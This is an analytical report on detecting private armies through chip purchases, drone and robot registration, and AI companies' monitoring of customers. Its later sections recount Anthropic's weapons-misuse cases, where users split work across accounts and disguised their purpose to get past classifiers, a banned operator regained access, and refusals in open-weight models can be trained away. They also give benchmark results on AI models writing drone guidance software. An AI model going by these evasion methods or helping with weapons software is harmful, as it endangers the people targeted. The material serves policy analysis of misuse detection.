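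### The chips inside drones

Export controls haven't kept small AI chips out of weapons. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, but in June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin. The Jetson is a computer about the size of a bank card, made for robots, cameras and other machines that process images on the spot. The drone in the Zaporizhzhia petrol station attack a year later also used an Nvidia chip.

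A private army could probably get these chips more easily than Russia did. In most countries it could order them from an electronics shop, and if Nvidia's were unavailable, other companies sell chips that can run a small vision model.

The rules for large chips barely cover the small ones in drones. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft Chip Security Act explicitly excluded consumer hardware and "edge devices", which are machines such as cameras and drones that run AI where they collect the data. The exclusion makes sense because tracking every such device would mean tracking a large part of the electronics industry. Even a rule that counted all the chips in a drone force together would need a very low threshold, since a thousand of the smaller Jetson Orin modules have only about as much computing power as 10 to 40 H100s.

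The purchase could still be a useful lead. A thousand modules at $250 to $500 each would cost $250,000 to $500,000, and a dealer might remember a new customer who placed an order that large. But the lead would come from a sale of drone parts and would not require anyone to measure computing power.

### What chip smuggling shows about enforcement

The United States has tried to keep its best AI chips out of China since 2022, with far more effort than any government has put into looking for private armies' computers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone.

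These estimates depend heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Known allegations, many of them unproven, add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of all diversion is detected, though it allows for a range of 10% to 80%. The one-quarter figure is an informed guess based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Trade records give some independent evidence of chip smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced other chips through purchases by universities. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled chips and chips rented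 remotely together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

The 1,000 chips that could run 10,000 agents are about 0.15% of Epoch AI's central estimate. If American enforcement missed most of the chips in that estimate, it could easily miss 1,000. The comparison is imperfect because smugglers had a huge market in China, where reselling the chips is legal. A private army couldn't count on such a market, but in the United States or Europe it could buy the chips lawfully.

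Very large orders sometimes attract attention. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was big enough to trigger a compulsory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those that smugglers allegedly diverted.

### Would a large AI workforce stand out?

Buying 1,000 H100s would cost about $25 million, and running them would take more than a megawatt of power. If the buyer were a private person, or a company with no obvious business, a chip registry could flag the purchase and an investigator could ask what it was for. Monitoring compute might then produce a lead that no recruit or neighbour could, because AI agents would have replaced the staff who might have talked.

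But it isn't clear why a private army would want so many agents, since agents in a data centre can't install batteries or explosives. A handful of people planned the Equatorial Guinea plot. A hundred agents could do a lot of purchasing, scheduling and programming, and they would need only about ten chips, which fit in two servers.

Watching a captured town wouldn't take many chips either. If 10,000 cameras each sent five images a second to the small vision model, eight or nine H100s could process them all. An owner would need thousands of chips only for something much more ambitious, such as running a national government's offices after a coup or carrying out a huge cyberattack campaign.

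Having that much compute would be a weak signal of an armed force at large technology companies, the private owners most likely to have it. A company with 100,000 chips could run 10,000 agents on 1% of them without buying anything or using noticeably more electricity, and a registry would still show all the chips in their expected locations.

Chip purchases become a weaker signal every year as the industry grows. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which also found that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. If that continued for three years, a purchase of 1,000 H100s would be one-sixteenth as large a share of the market as it is now.

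### Efficient models and scattered chips

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. If that amount falls by two-thirds each year, roughly the past rate for language models, a model that once took 10^25 operations would take about 4×10^22 after five years. A developer could then train it in 100 days on 16 H100s instead of nearly 4,000, and neither electricity records nor satellite images would reveal the work. A fixed compute threshold would still catch the newest and largest models, but not models trained later to match today's.

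A private army can download an open-weight model, which its developer has released for anyone to run. The developer may have reported the training run to the European Commission, but people who download the model don't have to report anything.

Splitting the work between sites also makes it harder to detect. Forty sites with 100 chips each could in principle share a training run that would otherwise need a building with 4,000. This is difficult because chips usually have to exchange updates constantly during training, and ordinary internet connections are slow. Newer methods exchange updates less often but lose some efficiency. BIS anticipated part of this problem in its November rule, which adds up the compute in linked data centres that operate as a single system.

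Agents are much easier to spread out than a training run, since two agents working on different tasks may hardly need to communicate. An owner could rent 1,000 chips from 50 cloud companies, 20 from each. Each company would see a small customer, and finding the total would require comparing all 50 customer lists. Even that comparison might not reveal the total if the owner used a different shell company for each account.

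Foster wants to go further than location checks, with a law in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips and a check before a chip could connect. The licence would at least attach a name to each chip, including those that never leave the United States. For rented chips, though, the name would presumably be the cloud company's, and the government would still depend on that company to know its customers.

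## Can the production and sale of robots and drones be monitored?

Governments could count humanoid robots fairly well as long as only a few specialised factories make them. It is probably too late to do the same for small drones, because anyone can build one from ordinary civilian parts. Registration gives the police a lot of information about honest owners but very little about people willing to fly unregistered drones.

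*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that countries could agree to monitor the production and distribution of robots and their components. Inspectors would get access to broad financial data that companies normally keep private and occasionally visit sites. The aim is to give each country early warning of how far others have automated their work.

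The proposal rates this monitoring as highly feasible and estimates it would take one to two years to set up. "High" means that its authors know of no major technological obstacle. The rating also assumes a political effort on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, so it is a poor guide to what a government could do with an ordinary budget and public support.

Scher and Thiergart were thinking mainly of agreements between states, such as one between the United States and China. They expect robots to be widely used in the economy, which makes them easier to monitor than a secret robotics programme. A private army would be much more like the secret programme. If a country sold 100,000 robots a year and 1,000 went to a private army, those would be only 1% of the total, and national sales figures wouldn't reveal them.

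Scher and Thiergart say that many of their mechanisms could also work inside one country. But a government looking for a private army would need the names of individual buyers. It could also order a shop to hand over its records or get a warrant to search a warehouse, which foreign inspectors can't do.

### From parts to owner

A small FPV drone consists of a frame, four motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a flight controller, which is the circuit board that keeps it stable. A humanoid robot has roughly 20 to 40 powered joints, each with an actuator that usually combines a motor, gears and sensors.

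| Stage | Small drone | Humanoid robot | What a state could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets | About 20 grams | Up to a few kilograms | License exports |
| Motors and actuators | Many suppliers | Fewer suppliers, and harder to replace | Make suppliers report unusual orders |
| Batteries | Common hobby batteries | Special packs, often with common cells | Very little |
| Assembly | A workbench is enough | Usually a specialised factory | Inspect factories and count what they make |
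| Import | Thousands fit in one shipping container | Bulky and easier to count | Compare customs records with sales |
| Sale | Shops, websites and private sellers | Often direct from the maker | Record the buyer's name |
| Use | Can fly without the maker's help | Usually needs updates and repairs | Link each machine to an owner |

Magnets are the most concentrated part of the supply chain. China makes around 90% of the world's strong rare-earth magnets, and in April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare earths and for magnets containing them. Elon Musk told investors that month that China wanted assurances that the magnets for Tesla's humanoid robot would not be used for military purposes. A licence requirement can therefore make a large manufacturer explain what it is building.

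Tracking magnets would do much less to expose someone with a thousand drones. At 20 grams of magnets per drone, the fleet would need about 20 kilograms, roughly as much as 10 to 20 electric cars. The owner also wouldn't have to import magnets, because hobby shops sell motors by post with the magnets already inside.

Most other drone parts are easy to replace. Batteries and motors come from many companies, and anyone can download free flight-control software. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered 1,000 FPV drones it had assembled from Ukrainian-made parts, though some materials in those parts probably still came from abroad. Ukraine needed a wartime industry to do this, but a private builder in a peaceful country could order Chinese parts.

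Finished drones come from far fewer companies. The Chinese company DJI has 70% to 80% of the global commercial market, according to Open Magazine's *Beijing Drone Sales Ban*. If a government persuaded or forced DJI to record every buyer, the records would cover most of the drones that businesses buy. But strict controls on DJI would give an owner who wanted to avoid being recorded a reason to build drones from parts.

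Humanoid robots are much easier to count than drones. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 of them worldwide in 2025. Ukraine used about that many drones every two days. A customer who wanted 1,000 humanoids that year would have needed one in every 13 shipped, and the makers would have noticed. They would also have stayed in touch with the customer, because the robots need software updates and spare parts.

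This advantage will shrink as production grows and owners start to resell their robots. A government would find it much easier to start a register of humanoids while there are few to trace.

### What American registration and Remote ID can reveal

In the United States, owners must register most drones before flying them outdoors, but someone could keep a thousand unregistered drones in a warehouse without breaking this rule. Shops also don't have to record who buys a drone, so the authorities can't find unregistered drones by comparing sales with the register.

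The FAA's register had about 424,000 active commercial drones at the end of 2025, according to an FAA forecast quoted by Unmanned Airspace. A private person who registered 1,000 drones would stand out, but a company that registered as many and claimed to run drone light shows probably wouldn't.

Most drones that need registration must also have Remote ID, a radio signal that works like a number plate. The drone broadcasts an identification number, its position, height and speed, and its operator's position. If the owner has added a separate module to an older drone, the signal gives the take-off point instead of the operator's position. Many phones can pick up the broadcast, but only the FAA and authorised agencies can match the number to a name in the register.

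Compliance with Remote ID has been poor. *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the FAA by the university consortium ASSURE, reports that in April 2025, more than a year after the agency's grace period ended, owners had recorded Remote ID equipment for 40% of registrations. The rate was 50% for commercial registrations (207,665 of 415,095) and 31% for recreational ones (139,166 of 456,169).

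These figures cover registrations rather than flights. They leave out unregistered drones, and some owners may have had the equipment without recording it. The study also placed receivers near several American airports, but these detected only drones that were broadcasting, so they could not measure compliance in the air.

The law firm Rupprecht Law found similar problems when it checked about 7,500 registered aircraft from DJI and three other companies that make crop-spraying drones. About 62% appeared not to comply. The firm thinks many operators don't know about the problem. If so, the lack of a signal is weak evidence of bad intent, and if police investigated every drone that wasn't sending one, most of the operators they found would be farmers and hobbyists.

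The signal also doesn't travel far. A receiver company estimated its range at about three nautical miles in towns and seven in the countryside. Even at the longer range, covering the 48 connected American states would take at least 15,000 receivers, assuming their coverage did not overlap. New York City would need only about ten, so a city could watch its own airspace much more easily than the federal government could watch the whole country. There was no combined national network when ASSURE published its study. The FAA had considered making drones report over the internet but dropped the idea after public opposition and technical objections.

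Police have also been slow to use the system. GAO's *Drones* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that state and local police knew little about Remote ID. By January 2026 the FAA had built a tool that lets authorised users look up a drone's registration, and the Department of Homeland Security had an agreement to use it. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, had chosen not to take part and had no direct access. A separate Homeland Security app for police had missed its target date of August 2025, and GAO was still waiting for an update.

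Remote ID could still help catch someone preparing an attack, mainly during test flights. If the owner left the signal on, repeated flights from one warehouse would create a record of the place and the operator's position. Researchers are also developing software to guess a drone's purpose from its path. For example, a drone that flies back and forth in parallel lines is probably making a map, and one that keeps diving at the same spot might stand out. This would work only if a receiver was in range and somebody had saved the data.

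An owner who knew about the system could turn it off or build drones without it. An owner who stopped the test flights early wouldn't look unusual, since most of the drones in the ASSURE study appeared in only one calendar month.

### China's real-name rules and the Beijing ban

Since 1 May 2026, buyers of new drones in China have had to register under their real names before they can activate them, according to Caixin's *China to Require Real-Name Registration for All New Drones* (2025). A new drone that complies with this rule shouldn't work until someone has registered it, whereas an American can illegally fly a new drone without registering it.

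Someone who activated a thousand drones would leave a thousand records, and these would be far more useful to investigators than the American register. The owner could spread the purchases among friends or pay strangers to use their names, but any of them could inform investigators. Building drones with free flight software would be safer for the owner, because that software has no activation step.

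It is hard to tell how many people comply with drone registration rules. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to implement new drone regulations* (2026) reports that the city had about 220,000 drones under real-name registration at the end of 2025. This figure doesn't give a compliance rate without an estimate of the number of unregistered drones.

Beijing has gone much further. The city made its entire area restricted airspace in August 2025, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Entire Beijing Region Designated as 'No Drone Zone'* (2025). In May 2026 it extended its controls to buying, moving and storing drones. Caixin's *Beijing to Impose Sweeping Drone Sales Ban From May 1* (2026) reports that Beijing was the first Chinese city to ban all drone sales and rentals.

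Beijing's rules also forbid people to bring drones or their core components into the city, except for owners who had registered before May, according to ARY News' *China to ban drone sales in capital over security fears* (2026). Online shops may not ship drones there, and existing owners had three months to register with their local police. DJI's shops stopped selling drones before the deadline, according to City News Service's *Beijing to Ban Drone Sales, Tighten Airspace Control*.

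The storage limit matters most for finding a private army. Inside Beijing's sixth ring road, an area about three times the size of Singapore, residents may keep no more than three drones or ten core components at one address, according to the news site LatestLY. An owner would need 334 addresses to store a thousand drones legally. Anyone who kept them all in one warehouse would break the rules, and the police wouldn't have to prove what the drones were for.

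Such a rule also helps bystanders recognise a problem. The Russian lorry driver who found Ukraine's drones before Operation Spiderweb accepted the story that they were for watching wildlife. In Beijing that story would have been much less convincing, because a lorry full of drones would very probably have been illegal whatever their purpose.

Someone could get around the city's ban by storing the drones in a neighbouring province and driving them in on the day of the attack. Most of the city boundary is too far from central Beijing for ordinary FPV drones to fly in from outside, so the owner would need vehicles, which the police would have to find among all the others entering the city. The ban would still force the owner to keep the stockpile farther from the target.

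A near-total ban is a heavy burden on lawful owners, and few countries would accept one for a whole city. The storage limit could work without the rest of the ban. A government could let people buy as many drones as they liked but require a licence to keep more than, say, 50 in one place. This would affect far fewer people, and it would cover home-built drones as well as bought ones.

### American limits on foreign drones

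The United States has restricted foreign drones for a different reason. Officials worry that Chinese companies could spy on Americans or cut off supplies. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve most radio equipment before sale, stopped authorising new foreign-made drone models. The decision also covers important foreign parts, including flight controllers, motors and batteries. DJI has appealed and estimates that the decision will cost it $1.5 billion in 2026, according to a CNN report carried by KION.

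The restriction provides no information about who owns a drone. It applies only to new models, so people can keep flying their old drones and shops can still sell previously approved models. Someone preparing an attack might have to pay more or settle for an older design.

Moving drone production to the United States could eventually make monitoring easier, because American inspectors would have access to the factories, which they don't have to DJI's. It could also make monitoring harder if many small manufacturers replace one dominant company, because regulators would then have to get the same records from all of them. China appears to be using its position as the main producer more directly. Its new aviation rules, which took effect in July 2026, cover the entire drone industry, including makers and importers, KION reports.

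### When can inspectors recognise a weapon?

Arms control research helps explain why drones are so hard to monitor. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, from rifles to satellites, and argues that two properties affect whether states can agree to limit a technology.

They call the first property distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the machines look like, how companies develop them, where people deploy them and how quickly someone could convert a civilian machine into a weapon. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are harder to tell apart.

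The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and civilian businesses use the technology. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology are likely to learn other things too, such as trade secrets or weaknesses in unrelated weapons, so states are less willing to let them in.

Control is most likely to work when a weapon is easy to recognise and has few uses, as with long-range missiles. It is least likely to work when the weapon looks like civilian technology and is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", because states need intrusive inspections but can't accept them. Control is easier when only one of these problems is present. Military and civilian nuclear technology can be hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so states have accepted close inspections. Tanks are common in armies but easy to recognise, so treaties can rely on limited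 checks.

The study's history of drones fits this account. Until 2006, military drones were easy to recognise because there were hardly any civilian ones. That year the FAA issued its first commercial drone licence, and the two kinds gradually came to look alike. A 1987 export control agreement covered drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. By 2012 it applied to only 7% of drone systems, and states had reached no new agreement by 2020, when the study ends.

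This evidence supports the theory but doesn't prove it. The researchers classified the technologies themselves, and governments may have rejected limits on drones simply because they wanted to use them. Similarly, an article in War on the Rocks argues that ordinary political disputes, as well as the difficulty of inspecting the technology, helped block a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons.

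Vaynman and Volpe did not classify humanoid robots or armed ground robots, but their test gives fairly clear results for both:

| Machine | Easy to tell from a civilian version? | Widely used? | Prospects for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | No | Yes, by armies and civilians | Poor |
| Humanoid robot | No | Not yet | Better now than later |
| Purpose-built armed ground vehicle | Yes | By some armies, hardly by civilians | Good |
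| Civilian ground robot with a gun added | Only after someone adds the gun | Increasingly | Poor until then |

A humanoid that carries boxes could in principle carry a rifle without any change to its body. To tell whether it was meant for combat, inspectors would have to examine its software or watch it train, which is much harder than counting robots. An armoured robot with a gun turret is easy to identify, and its maker can't plausibly claim it is for farming. But somebody could bolt a machine gun to a farm robot the night before an attack.

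The theory is about states that don't trust each other, so it overstates how hard it is for a government to police its own territory. A government that inspects a warehouse in its own country doesn't expose its military secrets to a rival, and it can force the owner to let inspectors in. Companies may still object to revealing trade secrets, but the government can overrule them.

Inspectors can enter a factory and still fail to recognise weapons, as the Allies found in Germany after the First World War. The peace treaty gave their inspectors broad access to German industry. Vaynman and Volpe recount that Germany had about 7,000 factories, many of which could make both civilian and military goods, and that one company built artillery under the cover of railway work. A police officer looking at a thousand unarmed drones would face the same difficulty unless the law limited how many the owner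 could have.

### The pledge not to arm robots

In October 2022 six robot makers signed an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. They promised not to arm their advanced mobile robots or help others do so. They also said they would review customers' plans where possible and look into technical features that could reduce the risk. The letter did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

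Nobody checks whether the signatories keep the promise, and there is no penalty for breaking it. It also doesn't cover their customers, some of whom have put weapons on the robots. In May 2024 the Chinese army showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia. Observers thought it was a Unitree model, though Unitree has said it doesn't sell to the military. The same year an American company, Throwflame, began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower for less than $10,000, which also appeared to be built on a Unitree machine. Neither case shows that Unitree broke its word, because anyone can buy a robot through a dealer and modify it.

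Other companies never made the promise. Ghost Robotics, an American company that had already let a partner display a rifle on its robot dog in 2021, did not sign. Foundation, a newer American company, has openly developed a humanoid for military and industrial work. A buyer who wants an armed robot can therefore go to a company that is willing to help.

The promise to review customers is the part of the pledge most useful for detecting private armies. A salesperson who asks why a new company wants 500 robots may be the first outsider to notice that its explanation makes no sense. But the pledge doesn't require manufacturers to tell anyone about a suspicious customer, so a buyer refused by one supplier could try another. Governments could fix that by making manufacturers report suspicious orders, as sellers of ingredients for explosives already must in the European Union. Reporting would work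 much better for humanoids than for drone parts, because sellers of drone parts have far more customers and know much less about them.

### Limits built into the machine

Manufacturers can also build limits into a machine's software. The most familiar is the no-fly zone, or geofence. The drone uses satellite navigation to check its position against a map and will not enter a forbidden area, such as the airspace around an airport. DJI used this system for years, but in January 2025 it replaced most of its American no-fly zones with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. American law had never required the zones. ASSURE warned that removing them could lead to more flights over protected sites.

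The same study contains good evidence that software limits affect ordinary users. American rules generally forbid flying small drones more than 400 feet above the ground, yet more than a fifth of the flights in the sample went higher. Few if any of those flights went above about 1,640 feet, the default maximum in a DJI app.

They could have removed DJI's limits with programs available online. A hobbyist may not bother to install one, but someone who has spent months preparing an attack would. A home-built drone has no geofence unless its builder adds one, and a drone that navigates by camera may not use the satellite positions that a geofence relies on. Geofences are therefore useful mainly for keeping careless pilots away from sensitive places, which also reduces false alarms for the police.

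A remote off switch would be more powerful. If a maker learned that a customer had armed its robots, it could cancel the robots' software licences or send an update that stopped them from moving. This would work better for humanoids than for drones because humanoids rely more on their makers for updates and repairs. The owner could disconnect the robots from the internet, but would then have to maintain the software without the maker's help.

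Hackers could also misuse the switch. In 2025 security researchers reported that one of Unitree's robot dogs came with an undocumented remote-access service that outsiders could have used to take control of it. A hacker who gained access to a similar switch for a police force's robots could turn them off during an attack. And a switch controlled by the manufacturer offers no protection if the private army is the manufacturer's own.

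## Can AI companies detect customers who are building weapons?

AI companies can detect some customers who are building weapons, and Anthropic has published six cases. But in the two most relevant here, Anthropic stepped in only after the users had working software. Companies also can't detect people who run an AI model on their own computers.

Drones need software to fight without pilots. Until recently, getting it usually meant hiring engineers, any of whom might have revealed the project. AI models can now do much of that work, but when a model runs on a company's servers, the company can read its customers' requests.

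### How a provider notices weapons work

The first check is usually a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a request, and often the reply, is to belong to a forbidden category such as weapons design. If the score is high enough, the system blocks the request immediately. Other software can later search stored conversations for patterns that the first check missed. In February 2026, Anthropic listed both methods among its protections against chemical and biological weapons, along with access controls and rewards for people who find flaws in the filters. Google also uses classifiers on its Gemini models and disables the accounts of malicious users.

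Work on drone weapons is harder for a classifier to detect than work on nerve agents, because steering a delivery drone to a doorstep takes similar code to steering a bomb there. A strict classifier would block many farmers and hobbyists, while a lenient one would miss weapons builders who describe their work in civilian terms.

Companies can learn more from a customer's whole history than from one message. Suppose a customer makes several requests, each of which someone building a weapon is twice as likely to make as an ordinary engineer. One such request is very weak evidence. Ten of them, if they are independent, multiply the odds by 2^10, or about 1,000. If one customer in a million is building a weapon, the ten requests raise the chance that this customer is building one to about one in a thousand, which might justify a closer look but not a ban. If the customer sends each request from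 a different account and the company hasn't linked the accounts, the odds for each account only double.

Investigators can link accounts through shared details such as a payment card, internet address or project file. They then read the conversations and try to work out who the users are. The company can ban the accounts, tell the authorities, warn other AI companies and use the case to improve its classifiers.

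Each step can fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. Filters also fail when they are on. In GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), testers triggered the safeguards of all four leading chatbots and still got usable attack plans from each.

### Six weapons cases

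Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, was the company's first threat report to include conventional weapons. It describes three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen:

| Country | Users | What they used Claude for |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen | A weapons cell in the north | Guidance software for rockets and missiles |
| Russia | A small freelance team | Software for an autonomous drone swarm |
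| Russia | A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Buying dual-use goods through other countries |
| China | Someone probably linked to a defence manufacturer | A specification and sales proposal for an anti-torpedo system |
| China | A military-industrial researcher | Software for jamming radars and ranking air-defence targets |
| China | The leader of a three-person team writing defence briefings | Research on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers |

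Governments, UN panels and outside researchers have traditionally discovered weapons projects by examining captured weapons and public records. An AI company can, in principle, see a project while the engineers are still writing the software, long before a test flight or an explosives purchase.

In the four cases that involved weapons software, the users already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. These cases are good evidence that AI can speed up skilled people's work, but weaker evidence that a militia leader with no technical background could use it to develop such software.

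### The Russian drone swarm

The Russian freelancers wanted to build a swarm of one-way FPV drones that could attack without human help. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write the software directly in their own files. The software was meant to let the drones share information, choose between attacking, observing and returning, and steer themselves to a target. The possible targets included people, and the onboard model could trigger a detonation without human approval.

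The team also trained an image-recognition model on combat footage from Ukraine to distinguish Russian equipment from the enemy's. They ran the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not report that any of the drones flew.

The team opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but began the swarm project only in mid-May. Anthropic's report covers activity that the company had stopped by August, so the team used Claude for the project for at most about three and a half months. That is short compared with the 18 months that Operation Spiderweb went undetected in Russia, but it was long enough for the team to write most of the system's main parts.

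Investigators linked nine accounts to the team, and eight of them did only ordinary freelance work. Someone reviewing those eight one at a time would have had no reason to suspect a weapon. The links let Anthropic ban the whole group, but that meant banning accounts that had done nothing visibly wrong. A drone company with one secret military project would look much the same.

Anthropic believes the team had ties to a regional university and was not part of the Russian state. The team claimed funding from several state bodies, including the Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic couldn't verify this. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) notes that another claimed funder, the Advanced Research Foundation, is sometimes compared to DARPA. Even if the claims are true, the case is a useful guide to what a private army's software team might look like. The team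 was small, did civilian work on the side and used tools that anyone could rent.

### The rocket cell in Yemen

The Yemeni cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres and a family of other missiles. Anthropic places the cell in northern Yemen but does not name an organisation. SecurityWeek's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) notes that the Houthis, an Iran-backed rebel movement, control that territory.

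The cell used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the first one's code. Together they adapted an open-source autopilot for the rocket's computer and ran flight simulations.

Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but let others through. In the weapons cases, users disguised their purpose and divided the work so that no single conversation revealed the whole project.

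The cell then launched a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the users returned to ask Claude what had gone wrong. At least one of their accounts therefore still worked after the launch. Anthropic hasn't said when it first became suspicious, so it may already have been investigating, but the bans came too late to prevent a live test.

### What the bans could not undo

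A ban stops a customer from getting more help from the company, but the customer keeps whatever it has already saved. By the time Anthropic banned the Yemeni cell's accounts, the cell had built simulation tools that ran offline without Claude. The Russian team had its code in its own files and had trained its image-recognition model on a rented computer. The Chinese researcher who ranked air-defence targets had connected his software to an AI model on an internal network.

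A ban may not stop the help for long. In a biological research case in the same report, the operator of a banned platform regained access to Claude within days. He had also arranged for another company's model to answer the requests that Claude refused.

Bans were the main thing Anthropic could do in these cases, since American police can't arrest an engineer in northern Yemen or Moscow. If a private army were in the United States or Europe, a report from the AI company could lead to a search warrant. An immediate ban might then be a mistake, because it would alert the owner, while police who had time to watch might find the workshop and the explosives. But leaving the account open would let the work continue, and the company would have to trust the police to act in time.

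### Fewer engineers, fewer informants

The Yemeni case suggests how AI could change the risk of exposure. Suppose a force needs ten people, five of them software engineers, and each person has the illustrative 5% chance of exposing the force. The overall chance of exposure is 40%. If AI replaces all five engineers, that chance falls to 23%.

The AI company could make up for the lost informants, but only if it had about a 23% chance of noticing the work and reporting it to someone who acted. Nobody knows the real figure. It is close to zero if the model runs on the owner's own computer or if the AI company is itself building the force.

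The comparison probably exaggerates how many people AI can replace. Anthropic's cases involved software, and someone would still have to build the drones and obtain the materials, which the company expects to remain a constraint. But software engineers are among the hardest people for a militia to recruit, and an experienced one is more likely than a driver to understand what the project is for. Replacing engineers with AI could therefore remove more potential informants than replacing the same number of drivers.

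### How well can AI models write drone software?

In Anthropic's simulated drone tests, AI models wrote and revised guidance software. The results give some idea of which models can replace these engineers. Each launch in the main test started with the drone in the air, 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle already marked in the first camera image.

Each model had five trials of 12 launches in each of nine settings, or 540 launches in all. The wind, the sensor errors and the vehicle's position varied, so a model could not simply memorise a solution. The best-known versions of the task gave these results:

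| Setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 70% | 15% |
| Bright vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Vehicle in dull colours | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| All nine settings | 20% | 13% | 1.6% |

Each setting had 60 launches, so 1.6% is a single hit. Nearly all of Kimi K3's hits were on the parked vehicle. Opus 5's hit rate fell from 47% to 30% when Anthropic added roadside clutter and changes of speed. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, surrounded by decoys or trying to escape.

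The rates include the early launches, when the software was still poor, so a model that found a good solution on its tenth attempt would get a low score even though its user would end up with working software. The final version matters more than the average to someone with months to prepare.

Kimi K3 did much better at the simpler task of dropping a dummy load from a drone. It landed the load within five metres of a stationary target on 83% of flights, while Opus 5 did so on almost all of its flights. When the target moved slowly, Kimi K3 succeeded on 53% of flights and Opus 5 on 76%. In a navigation test, Kimi K3 flew well with a normal satellite signal but ended up more than 100 metres from its destination whenever the test disrupted the signal. When the signal cut out, Opus 5 got within five metres of the destination on about a third of flights. No model solved the version with the most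 aggressive false signals.

The simulation is easier than reality in some ways. For example, its images are much simpler than real streets. But it also lacks some advantages of real drones, which can carry better cameras or a separate device that tracks the target. The tests are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often a real drone would hit its target.

A private army's first attack in a peaceful country would probably meet few defences, so the easier settings are more relevant to it. The open-weight model also came closest to the best closed models in those settings.

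### Models and autopilots that nobody watches

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer cannot see the requests, block them or cut off the user's access. Any refusals built into the model remain, but users can often remove them with further training. If the user rents the model from a hosting company, that company could monitor the requests, though it may have less reason to than the developer of a famous chatbot.

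Much of the other software is also free. Anthropic's simulated drone used Betaflight, which hobbyists install on racing drones. Ukraine's drones in Operation Spiderweb reportedly used ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that can fly an aircraft along a planned route. ArduPilot's developers have promised not to help people turn it into a weapon, but its licence lets anyone use the code for any purpose. A download is not a useful lead because drone makers, universities and thousands of hobbyists also download the software.

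An AI company therefore sees only the part of the work that its customer can't get elsewhere. A remote-controlled drone may need no new software, but an autonomous swarm needs much more, which is why the Russian team spent so long using Claude.

How long that remains true depends on the gap between open and closed models. Anthropic found that the open-weight models it tested usually fell between its mid-range Sonnet and its strongest Mythos models, and it expects the gap to close eventually. The size of the gap depends on the task. When Anthropic tested how well models could work out where photographs were taken, the open-weight Kimi K3 placed 16.7% of them within a kilometre and Opus 5 placed 18.0%, but Kimi K3's typical error was about twice as large.

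Suppose open models stay nine months behind closed ones. Each new ability would then be available only through companies that can monitor its use, until anyone could download it nine months later. Monitoring would keep working for the most advanced projects, because those would always need the newest closed models. But it would only delay any particular weapon, since a patient owner could wait nine months and do the work unobserved.

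Whether an owner can avoid monitoring by waiting for better open models depends on the target's defences. If guards start using decoys and jamming, last year's software may no longer work, and the owner may have to go back to a company that monitors its customers. If the target has no defences, monitoring stops being useful against that kind of attack once an open model can write adequate software.

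Copying could also shorten the gap. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Moonshot, which makes Kimi, of using Claude's answers to train its own models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Moonshot. In one ten-day period, almost 300,000 requests allegedly came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If anyone can open that many fraudulent accounts, a private army should be able to open the nine it needs.

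Some users will choose a monitored model even when they have an alternative. The Chinese air-defence researcher had his own model and used Claude anyway, presumably because it was better or more convenient. Monitoring could keep catching careless or impatient people long after open models become good enough to use instead.

### How much do the published cases prove?

Anthropic says it investigated multiple weapons developers over the past year, and it published details of six cases that it picked for being notable. Nobody outside the company knows how many cases it left out, and even Anthropic doesn't know how many it missed, so the six could be most of the total or a tiny part of it.

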